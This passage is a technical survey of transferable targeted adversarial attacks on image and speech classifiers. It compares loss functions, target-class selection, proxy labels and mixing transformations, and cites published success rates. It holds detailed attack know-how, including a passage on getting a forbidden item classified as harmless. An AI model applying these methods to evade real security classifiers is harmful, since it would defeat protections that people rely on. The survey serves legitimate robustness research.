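In 2020 most researchers still thought it very hard to make an unseen ImageNet network give a chosen label. Sharma and colleagues had succeeded using long runs with random resizing, but at twice the usual budget. Other published attacks typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer. The papers that changed researchers' minds started with the loss function.

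### A gradient that shrinks as the attack succeeds

A classifier computes a logit for every class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$ and $t$ for the target class. The target's probability is $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the cross-entropy loss of a targeted attack and its derivative are

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

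The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit $z_t$ is −0.9 when the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 10%, but only −0.01 at 99%. Raising the logit further then hardly lowers the loss, even though a victim model may still classify the input as another class. With the loss $L_{logit} = -z_t$, the derivative stays at −1 whatever the surrogate's probability for the target class.

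### The Poincaré distance and the triplet loss

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, attributed much of the failure of targeted attacks to shrinking gradients. When the latest gradients are small, older ones dominate the running total that momentum follows, so successive perturbations point in almost the same direction. The researchers called this effect "noise curing". They argued that a steady direction helps an untargeted attack leave the original class, whereas a targeted attack has to keep adjusting its direction to reach the region of one particular class.

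Their replacement for cross-entropy measures how far the surrogate's output is from the target label with the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry:

$$d(u,v) = \text{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ is a list with 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The label $v$ lies on the surface of a ball of radius 1, and distances grow without limit towards that surface, so Li and colleagues lowered the 1 to 0.9999 to keep the distance finite. As $u$ approaches the label, the same small movement changes the distance more, so the gradient grows instead of shrinking.

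They also wanted to push the image away from its true class $y$, which the targeted loss had ignored. For this they added a triplet loss, a tool from methods that train networks to tell similar and dissimilar images apart:

$$L_{trip} = \left[D(z,t) - D(z,y) + \gamma\right]_+, \qquad D(z,c) = 1 - \frac{|z_c|}{\|z\|_2}$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, so the triplet loss is zero once the logits are closer to the target class than to the true class by at least the margin $\gamma$. The paper uses $\gamma = 0.007$. The full loss is the Poincaré distance plus 0.01 times the triplet loss.

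Li and colleagues attacked five networks at once for 20 steps, with a budget of 16, and tested on a sixth. With DI, average targeted success on the held-out network was 29.1% for cross-entropy, 35.9% for the Poincaré distance and 38.0% for the full loss. With translation smoothing, the figures were 30.6%, 38.3% and 39.4%. Most of the gain came from the Poincaré distance. On the surrogates, the full loss with DI reached the target class for only 88.2% of images, which suggests that 20 steps were too few. Adversarially trained victims classified at most 1.5% of images as the target class with DI, and 8.4% to 18.1% with smoothing.

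### The plain logit loss and 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues tried the simpler loss, $-z_t$. They ran every attack for 300 steps using DI, translation smoothing with a small kernel, and momentum, and moved each pixel by 2 per step within a budget of 16. The table gives targeted success in per cent on 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

| Victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
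|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Poincaré and triplet | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| VGG-16 | Poincaré and triplet | 18.8 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Inception v3 | Poincaré and triplet | 2.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
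| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

Against DenseNet-121, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss gained 2.4 points at 20 steps, and running cross-entropy for 300 steps instead of 20 gained 15.7. Making both changes gained 45.6 points, far more than the sum of the separate gains. A researcher who compared the losses at 20 steps would have seen little reason to prefer the logit loss. Gu and colleagues later wrote that the difficulty of making chosen labels transfer had been overestimated because evaluations stopped the optimisation too early.

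The gain also depended heavily on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, extra steps raised the logit loss's success rate from 3.6% to 13.2% but did not help cross-entropy, which never exceeded 0.5%. Examples made on Inception v3 succeeded at most 5.3% of the time on any victim, whichever of the three losses was used. Zhao and colleagues suggested that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make better surrogates because of their skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow.

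These results also depended on input transformation. With cross-entropy, DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while smoothing alone or momentum alone barely improved on the plain attack. Combining all three worked best. Zhao and colleagues attributed DI's advantage over smoothing to the new random transformation it draws at every step, since the smoothing kernel never changes. Sharma and colleagues had also found that extra steps barely helped without random resizing. Every attack in the table above uses DI, so the table shows what the logit loss adds to DI but not how well the loss would work without it.

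The choice of loss made less difference when the attack used several networks at once. Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of test as Li and colleagues, in which the victim has close relatives among the surrogates. At 20 steps, cross-entropy averaged 51.6%, the Poincaré and triplet loss 56.8% and the logit loss 57.8%. At 100 steps, the averages were 87.7%, 84.4% and 88.1%, so the Poincaré and triplet loss went from clearly beating cross-entropy to last place. Even at 20 steps, plain cross-entropy beat the best result Li and colleagues had reported for the same kinds of networks, 39.4%. The settings differed in several ways, including a step size of 2 instead of 0.8, and such details can evidently matter more than a new loss.

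For a harder test, they used one network from each of the ResNet, DenseNet, VGG and Inception families, attacked three and held out the fourth. Here the logit loss clearly beat both alternatives.

They then computed examples on all four networks and sent them to Google Cloud Vision, using 100 pictures that the service had labelled correctly. The service returns up to ten labels, each with at least 50% confidence. A targeted attack counted as successful if the target class, or a label with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list. Of the 100 images, the logit loss succeeded on 18, the Poincaré and triplet loss on 8, and cross-entropy on 7. Untargeted success, where the true class disappeared from the list, was 51 images each for the logit loss and cross-entropy, and 44 for the Poincaré and triplet loss.

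Before this work, the best targeted results came from methods that trained extra models for each target class, such as TTP, which trains one image generator per class. With ResNet-50 as the only known model and a budget of 16, TTP reached 79.6% on DenseNet-121 and the logit attack 75.9%. With four ResNets, the logit attack reached 99.4% and TTP 92.9%. When Zhao and colleagues halved the budget, the gap widened, with the logit attack at 92.6% and TTP at 63.2%. The logit attack needed no training, but it took about three seconds to optimise each image.

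When Zhao and colleagues removed the budget, the finished images showed recognisable features of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that many models learn and people can understand, whereas less meaningful patterns suffice for an untargeted attack. They also ran the attack on a plain grey image and added the perturbation to all 1,000 pictures. The perturbation produced the target class for 22.8% of them on ResNet-50, compared with 9.2% for cross-entropy.

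### Temperature, margin and angle

The next explanation involved the logit margin, which is the target logit's lead over the other classes, as well as the target logit itself. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the margin on 50 examples made on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy the margin rose for a few steps and then stopped growing, while the largest logits started to fall together. This can happen because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Under the logit loss both the target logit and the margin kept rising, although other classes' logits rose too.

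Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy and rescaled the logits to stop the margin from levelling off so early. They tested three versions:

- Temperature: divide every logit by a constant $\tau$, so that $\tilde z_j = z_j/\tau$. The surrogate then needs a margin $\tau$ times as large to reach the same probability.
- Margin: divide every logit by the current gap between the two highest. Once the target class ranks first, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so its probability stays below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%.
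- Angle: drop cross-entropy and maximise the cosine between the image's features in the surrogate's last layer and the weights that the surrogate uses to score the target class. The attack can't improve this cosine merely by making all the features larger.

The table shows targeted success on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, averaged over five runs. The other settings and most of the code match those of Zhao and colleagues. Rerunning the two older losses gave results within a point of the earlier ones.

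| Loss | ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, τ = 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 (ordinary) | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 2 | 67.7 | 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 5 | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 10 | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 20 | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 100 | 72.3 | 13.9 |
| Logit | 71.8 | 13.9 |
| Margin | 76.5 | 14.5 |
| Angle | 77.2 | 0.5 |
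| Angle with τ = 5 | 82.4 | 2.3 |

Dividing the logits by 5, a one-line change, nearly doubled cross-entropy's success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. No version was best in every setting, though. The angle loss failed on VGG-16, which Weng and colleagues could not explain, and the best temperature varied with the surrogate. On Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss reached the target for 16 of 100 images, compared with 15 for a temperature of 5 and 12 for the margin version, so the advantage over the logit loss did not carry over to the commercial service.

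In the published journal version, Weng and colleagues also tested the attacks on transformers, a newer family of networks. DeiT-B, one transformer, assigned the target class to at most 2.2% of the examples made on another, ViT-B/16. The attacks overfitted the surrogate when they ran for more than 20 steps, so the evidence for long runs comes from convolutional networks.

### What a sign update leaves of the vanishing gradient

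I-FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient moves a pixel as far as a large one unless it is exactly zero. All these papers nonetheless describe the problem with cross-entropy as a gradient that becomes too small. Weng and colleagues give 10 as a typical margin at which cross-entropy saturates. Against a single competing class, that margin scales the gradient by about 0.00005, which is still easily large enough for a computer to determine its sign.

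Their formula for the gradient, rearranged, separates its size from its direction:

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\left(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i \nabla_x z_i\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}$$

The vanishing factor $1-p_t$ multiplies every pixel's entry equally, so the sign function removes it and leaves the bracketed term. That term raises the target logit and lowers a weighted average of the other logits, where each class's weight is its share $q_i$ of the remaining probability. The logit loss has only the target term.

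Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target logit by 2 per unit and the strongest competitor's logit by 3 per unit, and leaves a third class's logit unchanged. The competitor has 90% of the probability not assigned to the target.

| Loss | Target's probability | Gradient at the pixel | Attacker's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90% | +0.07 | darker |
| Cross-entropy | 99% | +0.007 | darker |
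| Cross-entropy, τ = 5 | 61% (99% before rescaling) | −0.014 | brighter |
| Logit | any | −2 | brighter |

The gradient falls tenfold between the first two rows, but the step stays the same. Changing the loss reverses the step, because ordinary cross-entropy mainly raises the target above one competing class. A temperature of 5 spreads the remaining probability more evenly over the competing classes, which is enough to reverse the step in this example. At very high temperatures all classes count almost equally, and Weng and colleagues show that the direction then approaches that of the logit loss. Their results at τ = 100 agree closely with this.

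With momentum, gradient size can also affect the direction of an attack. If the attack adds raw gradients to the running total, an early gradient of size 1 can outweigh dozens of later ones of size 0.01. The standard MI-FGSM rule prevents this by dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm. Li and colleagues left out that division because it gives every step the same weight. In an attack like theirs, shrinking gradients could stop the direction from changing. They also reported very similar successive steps under the standard rule, but a running total that never decays becomes harder to redirect as it grows, whichever loss is used. They measured the similarity on ten images.

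The rule in Zhao and colleagues' paper includes the division. If their code follows it, the gradient's size has no effect in their single-surrogate tests either. This also weakens their explanation for the poor ensemble results of the Poincaré and triplet loss. They say its growing gradients make the steps too large, but each step moves a pixel by at most 2 under any of the losses.

In one side experiment, they attacked images without a budget and switched momentum off because it hurt results there. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, cross-entropy reached the target class on DenseNet-121 for 69.3% of 4,000 images, the logit loss for 84.1%, and the Poincaré and triplet loss for 88.1%. On VGG-16 the figures were 54.1%, 74.2% and 67.8%. Both alternatives therefore beat cross-entropy by more than 13 points on each model. If these attacks kept the usual sign update, gradient size could not have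 affected the results, which is strong evidence that the difference comes from gradient direction, at least without a budget.

The older Carlini and Wagner loss subtracts the target logit from the highest other logit, usually with a cap on the margin. Without the cap, its gradient does not shrink as the surrogate grows confident. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that, with or without the cap, adversarial examples made with this loss transferred consistently worse than those made with the plain logit loss. An earlier version of their paper reported an average deficit of about 20% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They suspected that pushing down other classes interferes with raising the target.

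The temperature results suggest that pushing against competitors does not always harm transfer. Success from ResNet-50 peaked at a temperature of 5 and then fell by about six points. If any push did harm, success should have risen steadily with temperature, up to the level of the logit loss. The target logit climbed higher under the logit loss than at a temperature of 5, so a higher target logit does not guarantee better transfer. A mild push spread over many competitors seems to help on ResNet-50, perhaps because a victim's strongest competitor is often a different class from the surrogate's. On VGG-16, high temperatures worked best and the push brought no clear benefit.

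Later papers returned to suppressing some of the non-target classes. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) warns that the plain logit loss can let the original class's logit rise along with the target's, and proposes a balanced loss that includes both. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) treats the pull back towards the original class and the vanishing gradient as separate problems, and describes an attack, SupHigh, that suppresses every label in which the surrogate has high confidence. Choosing the temperature remained difficult in practice. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) recommends a temperature of 5 for ResNet-50, 10 for DenseNet-121 and the margin version for VGG-16, and proposes a normalised rescaling so that attackers don't have to make this choice for each new surrogate.

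## 2019 to 2025: how the choice of target class changes success

Researchers have also run the same attack while changing only the target class, which the comparisons of losses kept the same for each image. In one such test, success on the victim model ranged from under 2% to 38%.

### Four ways to choose a target

Most targeted tests draw the target class at random. Another method chooses the target by its rank in the surrogate's predictions for the unaltered image. If the surrogate classifies the image correctly, the true class ranks first and the second-ranked class is the wrong class with the highest score.

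A third method targets the class at the bottom of that ranking. Kurakin and colleagues had already done this in 2016 to avoid trivial errors between similar classes. For a good classifier, the least likely class is usually unrelated to the picture.

The fourth method is to try every wrong class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) called this MultiTargeted and used it for white-box tests. A classifier errs when any wrong class's logit $z_t$ exceeds the true class's logit $z_y$, so the tester runs a separate attack for each wrong class $t$ to increase $z_t - z_y$.

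Suppose class A's score is 1 below the true class's and class B's is 3 below. Within the perturbation budget, an attack can raise A's score relative to the true class's by only 0.8, but B's by 4. An attack that always targets the closest competitor will target A and fail, even though an adversarial example of class B exists. MultiTargeted finds it by running one attack per wrong class, which takes 999 runs on ImageNet.

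The tester can count an image as broken if any run succeeds, because the tester sees the victim model's outputs. A transfer attacker could also make 999 examples on a surrogate, but would not know which to submit.

### Success falls with the target's rank

*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) measured success for target classes at five ranks. The attack uses an intermediate layer of the surrogate instead of its output. It alters the image until its features at that layer have statistics similar to those of a photograph of the target class, regardless of where those features occur in the picture. Two versions compare the pictures' feature vectors pair by pair, using either dot products or squared dot products. A third matches only the mean and variance of each channel.

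The experiment used 5,000 images that all four networks classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of about 18 and 20 attack steps. The table gives the percentage of examples made on DenseNet-121 that ResNet-50 assigned to the target class. The third column counts only the examples that DenseNet-121 also assigned to the target class.

| Target's rank | Squared dot products | Same, surrogate successes only | Dot products | Mean and variance |
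|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 38.0 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| 10th | 21.1 | 26.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| 100th | 11.2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 500th | 5.1 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1,000th | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

For the best version, moving the target from 2nd to 10th place cost 17 points, and moving it down the remaining 990 places cost another 19. Low-ranked targets did not fail because the attack missed them on the surrogate. Among examples that had reached the target class there, success on the victim still fell from 44.9% to 2.2%. With random targets the best version reached 6.1%, between its results for the 100th and 500th ranks. (That test used a neighbouring layer of the surrogate.)

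The target's rank affected success more than the choice of method did. AA, an older feature attack that Gao and colleagues wanted to improve on, reached 1.8% with random targets and 18.9% with second-ranked ones. A paper that tested AA on second-ranked targets could therefore report three times the success rate of their better attack on random targets. Rank can also change which method looks better, since matching only the mean and variance did worse than dot products at the 2nd and 10th ranks but slightly better at the 100th and 500th.

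Twenty steps are few for a targeted attack, so success might fall less for low-ranked targets if the attack were better optimised. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test and found that, as the target moved down the ranking, success fell much less with the logit loss than with cross-entropy. Success still fell with the logit loss, so the choice of loss reduces the effect of rank but doesn't remove it.

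### Where untargeted examples land

An untargeted attack has no target class, but its loss still pushes the input towards some wrong classes more than others. With cross-entropy, each step lowers the true class's logit and raises an average of the other logits, weighted by each class's share of the remaining probability. Suppose the surrogate gives the true class, "pug", a probability of 90%, "bull mastiff" 8%, and all other classes 2% together. "Bull mastiff" then has a weight of 0.8, so the untargeted attack begins almost like a targeted attack towards the second-ranked class.

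Examples that transfer also tend to be given a wrong label that already ranked high for the original photograph. Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, collected 289,244 examples that had transferred between seven networks, including two transformers. All seven had classified the 19,025 original photographs correctly. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the five classes ranked highest for the original photograph. One of those five is the true class, so most errors fell on just four of the 999 possible wrong labels for each photograph.

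Many of the wrong labels were also close in meaning to the correct ones. Of the adversarial examples made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% received another canine label. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so an even spread over the wrong labels would have given 13% of the examples a canine label. For the 13 cat classes, the figure was 51.3%, compared with about 1% for an even spread. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such cases should count as adversarial successes, since a network might confuse two brown breeds of dog without any attack.

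Their procedure probably raised these figures. Each attack stopped as soon as the image became adversarial, leaving it just across a decision boundary, where similar classes are most likely. An attack that used its whole budget might move more images into less similar classes. Both attacks also targeted a selected class on the surrogate, but the analysis counted any wrong label on the second network, so the results depend partly on how they selected those classes.

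### Adding other labels to the loss

If a victim model tends to assign adversarial examples to high-ranked wrong classes, a targeted attack could try to lower the scores of those classes, as SupHigh does. Suppose the picture shows a pug and the target is "sea lion". The surrogate may already rank "sea lion" first while a victim still classifies the altered picture as a bull mastiff. Lowering the surrogate's score for "bull mastiff" may help the attack on the victim too, if both models confuse pugs with the same breeds.

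In a related approach, Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024), in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Feature Space Fine-Tuning*, run extra steps on a finished adversarial example to strengthen features of the target class in an intermediate layer and weaken those of the original class. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, later compared this method with other attacks, using "hen" as the target class, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16. Averaged over seven families of victim models, fine-tuning reached 16.5% success, compared with 5.3% for the logit loss and 5.6% for the rescaled logits of Weng and colleagues. This advantage is large, but it may not hold for other target classes, since the comparison used only one.

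Other methods add labels for the sake of variety. FoolMix blends gradients that it computes for several random labels, and VA-I-FGSM adds gradients for auxiliary classes, which are classes other than the true one. In its simplest form, the idea is to lower the average targeted loss over a set $K$ of wrong labels. The image then moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \nabla_x z_k - \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

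At the start, the surrogate assigns nearly all probability to the true class, so the second sum is roughly the gradient of that class's logit. The attack therefore lowers the true class's logit, as an ordinary untargeted attack does, but raises the logits of a random group of classes instead of the wrong class that the surrogate ranks highest. This could reduce overfitting if the highest-ranked wrong class differs between models. However, Ozbulak and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, because victim models most often misclassify adversarial examples into classes that a random group would usually leave out.

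FoolMix also mixes the input image, and VA-I-FGSM also takes larger steps, so their overall success rates do not show how much the extra labels contribute. Measuring that would require running each attack with and without the extra labels.

### Some classes are hard on some victims

Classes also differ for reasons that the surrogate's ranking does not capture. Xu and colleagues used CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, to compute a single perturbation for a target class and added it to every test image. This removes the variation that would come from adapting the perturbation to each picture. The table gives their targeted success in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with a budget of 32.

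| Target class | ResNet | VGG | ViT | Mean of seven families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| Tiger | 87.0 | 80.5 | 95.2 | 89.1 |
| Motorcycle | 82.4 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.5 |
| Cup | 65.3 | 75.8 | 97.9 | 78.7 |
| Road | 14.6 | 26.5 | 93.1 | 40.5 |

The "road" perturbation worked on 93.1% of images when the victim was a ViT, a transformer, so a failed optimisation can't explain its poor results on other networks. The difficulty came from the combination of class and victim. Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes depend on robust features, such as particular colours, that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. This does not explain why the transformers differed so much from the other networks. The transformers had started from weights pretrained on other data, and may have learned different cues from it.

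On ImageNet, the average success rates were 69.7% for "hen", 69.1% for "sombrero", 67.0% for "jeans", 64.4% for "amphibious vehicle" and only 23.0% for "Labrador retriever". The victim models ranked "Labrador retriever" among their top five labels for 63.4% of the images, so the perturbation often moved predictions towards the right kind of animal. The success rate was probably low because ImageNet's many other dog breeds competed with the target.

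The paper's main results use "bicycle" as the target class for CIFAR-100 and "hen" for ImageNet, which were the easiest of the five classes tested on each data set. Xu and colleagues probably did not choose them for that reason, since both are class number 8 and the paper also uses class 8 for its other two data sets. But the choice still raises the reported success rates. Averaged over all five classes, success would be 77.7% instead of 93.6% on CIFAR-100 and 58.6% instead of 69.7% on ImageNet.

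### Proxy labels

An attacker may want the victim to predict a class that the surrogate doesn't have. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that targets a proxy, which is a class that the surrogate has and that the victim tends to confuse with the desired one. To find proxies, the researchers recorded the victim's predictions on ordinary pictures from each of the surrogate's classes. If the victim labels most lizards "snake", then "lizard" is a promising proxy for "snake". This step needs a few queries to the victim, so the method is not a pure transfer attack, but the matches were intuitive enough that an attacker might guess many of them.

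They built 30 broad classes from ImageNet, each combining five original classes, and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the victims. They made each example with two surrogates together, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the average targeted success rate (%) on six victims for two attacks, one on the surrogates' output and one on their intermediate features.

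| Desired label | Proxy | Output attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | Spaniel | 13.8 | 69.2 |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Beetle | Other insects | 8.1 | 32.0 |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The feature attack did better for every pair in the table. Inkawhich and colleagues had expected this, because the surrogate's exact class boundaries have little relevance to a victim with other classes, but both models may have learned features such as scales or wheels.

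The choice of proxy mattered just as much. All the pairs in the table had strong matches on ordinary pictures, yet "small vehicle" worked as a proxy for "large vehicle" and "boat" did not. With "boat", the feature attack made the victim models err on 59.9% of images, but they labelled only 2.1% of images "large vehicle". If the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, each would have received 4.3%, so the attack disrupted the models without steering them towards the chosen label. A strong match on ordinary pictures therefore does not guarantee that the attack will add the features that caused the match.

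An identical label does not guarantee success either. In a second experiment, the surrogates were trained on ImageNet and the victims on Places365, a data set of scenes. Targeting "barn", which is a class in both data sets, succeeded for 20.9% of images. "Campsite" has no exact counterpart in ImageNet, but targeting "mountain tent" instead made the victims predict "campsite" for 59.5% of images.

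*Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows the victim's feature extractor but not its labels, or even how many there are. The feature extractor is the public pretrained part of the network, on which the victim's owner has trained a new final layer. The attack restores the original ImageNet final layer, ranks the ImageNet classes for the picture, and targets one of the high-ranked wrong ones. Against a victim that sorted small pictures into ten classes, the attack raised the error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%, while random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%.

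So about half of the increase did not require an attack. Abdelkader and colleagues also found that targeting more likely ImageNet classes caused more errors than targeting unlikely ones, even though the victim did not predict ImageNet classes. Features that are easy to change for one task seem easy to change for another. But this result provides little evidence about victims the attacker doesn't know, because the attacker and victim share nearly the whole network.

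### The starting picture

Success also depends on the image that the attacker alters. When Inkawhich and colleagues used "lizard" as a proxy for "snake", the feature attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. With "beetle" as the desired label, success ranged from 16% for fungi to 51% for terriers. No starting class was best for every target, and the researchers attribute the differences to unforeseen interactions between the features of the picture and those of the target.

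Success varies even more between individual pictures. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits and tried them on 100 victims. The victims had the same design and training data as the surrogate and differed only in their random initial weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the victims, and 2% of the victims gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. Most digits yielded examples that fooled hardly any victims, but a few yielded examples that fooled most of them. Different examples made from the same digit usually transferred about equally well.

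With small colour photographs and larger networks, the averages rose to 36% for any wrong label and 23% for the surrogate's label. The choice of photograph still explained much of the variation, but examples made from the same photograph now differed more. Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer attacks are of little use to an attacker who can't risk a failure, because nobody can predict whether a given example will work.

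Their choice of attack limits how well this conclusion generalizes. They used a variant of HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves each example very close to it, so a slight difference in the victim's boundary is enough to make the attack fail. MI-FGSM and the long targeted attacks push examples much further from the boundary, and their average success rates are far higher.

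The differences between pictures suggest that an attacker could gain by choosing an easy picture, but the attacker would have to recognise one without using the victim model. Katzir and Elovici tested the same digit examples on random forests, a type of classifier that combines many decision trees, and the forests misclassified 74% of them. An example's success on the neural networks correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success on the forests. A picture that is easy to attack on one kind of model may therefore be hard to attack on another.

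### A whole sentence as the target

In speech recognition, the attacker's target can be an entire sentence. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) altered 85 recordings so that speech recognisers would transcribe each one as a different sentence. They computed the perturbations on two surrogate models for up to 10,000 steps and used a third model to decide which version to keep. On average, the recordings had 1,000 times the energy of the added noise.

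They scored the same examples in two ways. The untargeted score is the word error rate against what the speaker said, capped at 100%. The targeted score is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's target sentence, with a minimum of zero.

| Victims | Untargeted score | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Six models pretrained on data like the surrogates' | 100% | 50% to 81% |
| Two models pretrained on other or additional data | 100% | 20% and 22% |
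| Four models without this kind of pretraining | 63% to 91% | 6% to 8% |

The pretraining is self-supervised, meaning the model learns from recordings without transcripts. On the eight models pretrained this way, the attack completely destroyed the true transcript, so the untargeted score can't distinguish between them, but their targeted scores differ widely. The attack still heavily damaged the transcripts of the other four models, but they transcribed almost none of the attacker's words.

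Even the targeted score counts partly correct sentences as partial successes. If a model got each word right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly only 11% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but an attacker who needs the exact sentence will succeed less often than these scores suggest.

Olivier and colleagues argue that a targeted attack on speech recognition transfers only if the two models' features overlap considerably, and that self-supervised training encourages this overlap. An untargeted attack needs much less overlap because any wrong transcript will do. The same reasoning fits images. For a photo of a dog, an attack needs little overlap to make the victim model misclassify it, more to make the model choose a related breed, and more still to make it choose one particular unrelated class from the 999 wrong ones.

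### When an easy class is a real advantage

The benefit of choosing an easy class depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs one particular label cannot choose the class, and results for second-ranked classes are a poor guide to that attacker's chances. Targeting a second-ranked class may also do almost no harm if it only makes the model confuse one breed of terrier with another.

An attacker who would accept any wrong label can choose any target class, but may gain little by choosing an easy one. The untargeted loss already pulls the image towards the surrogate's second-ranked class, and most transferred examples end up near the top of the ranking. Testing for a benefit would require comparing how often an attack aimed at an easy class causes any wrong label with how often an ordinary untargeted attack does, at the same budget and number of steps. Gao and colleagues count only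 hits on the target class, so their results by rank do not provide this comparison.

The choice of target class matters most when several labels, but not all, would meet the attacker's goal. For example, an attacker who wants a forbidden item to be classified as anything harmless can target the harmless class that the surrogate model ranks highest. This strengthens the attack while still meeting the goal, and the attacker can get the ranking without querying the victim model. Similarly, in a test by Inkawhich and colleagues, accepting either of two dog classes made the goal easier to reach but still useful.

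Trying many classes can also help if the attacker can submit many examples. If the results were independent, ten targets with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower because successes tend to cluster on certain pictures. It also can't fairly be compared with another attack's success rate on a single attempt, since it covers ten submissions.

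Choosing an easy target class makes the test easier but doesn't help compare methods. A comparison of two attacks needs the same images and the same assigned labels, and preferably results at several ranks, because the order of Gao and colleagues' variants changed between the 10th and 100th ranks. A test that assigns one class to all images needs to be repeated with several classes and several families of victim models. If Xu and colleagues had used only "road", their attack would have looked nearly useless against ResNets and excellent against transformers.

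## 2021 to 2026: mixing, cutting, warping and learned transformations

Random resizing and dimming leave the whole picture easy to recognise. From 2021, researchers tried harsher changes, blending in other photographs, altering the picture's frequencies, rearranging its parts and bending it. These attacks are untargeted, and most use momentum and the usual test settings. Many average 10 to 20 gradients per step, while DI uses one, so extra computation may explain part of their advantage over DI. Nearly all the published comparisons come from the papers that introduced the best-performing attack.

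### A faint second photograph

Mixup is a method for training classifiers on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, first tried mixup inside MI-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 71.8% on the surrogate and rose only from 43.6% to 44.2% on Inception v4. Wang and colleagues suspected that the second image took up too much of the blend, and that its label added the gradient of an unrelated class.

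Admix adds a smaller share of the second picture and keeps the original label:

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma\,(x + \eta\, x')$$

Here $x'$ is a random image from another class, $\eta$ is its strength (0.2), and $\gamma$ dims the blend. At each step the attack draws three such images and scales each blend to the same five brightness levels as the earlier attack with dimmed copies. It then averages the 15 gradients and uses the average in the usual momentum update. If a pixel has the value 100 in the attacked image and 200 in the added image, its value in the blend is 140, and its values in the five copies are 140, 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75.

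When $\eta$ is zero, Admix becomes the dimmed-copies attack, so comparing the two shows the effect of the added pictures. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding the pictures raised success from 69.4% to 82.6% on Inception v4 and from 62.7% to 75.2% on ResNet-101. Against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, success rose only from 17.3% to 19.2%.

Admix uses three times as many gradients as the dimmed copies alone. Repeating the dimmed copies would not help, because they contain nothing random and would give the same gradients each time. The added picture makes the gradients vary, but this comparison does not show that it has to be a photograph of another class, since random noise of the same strength might also have helped.

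Wang and colleagues did test two other ways of mixing:

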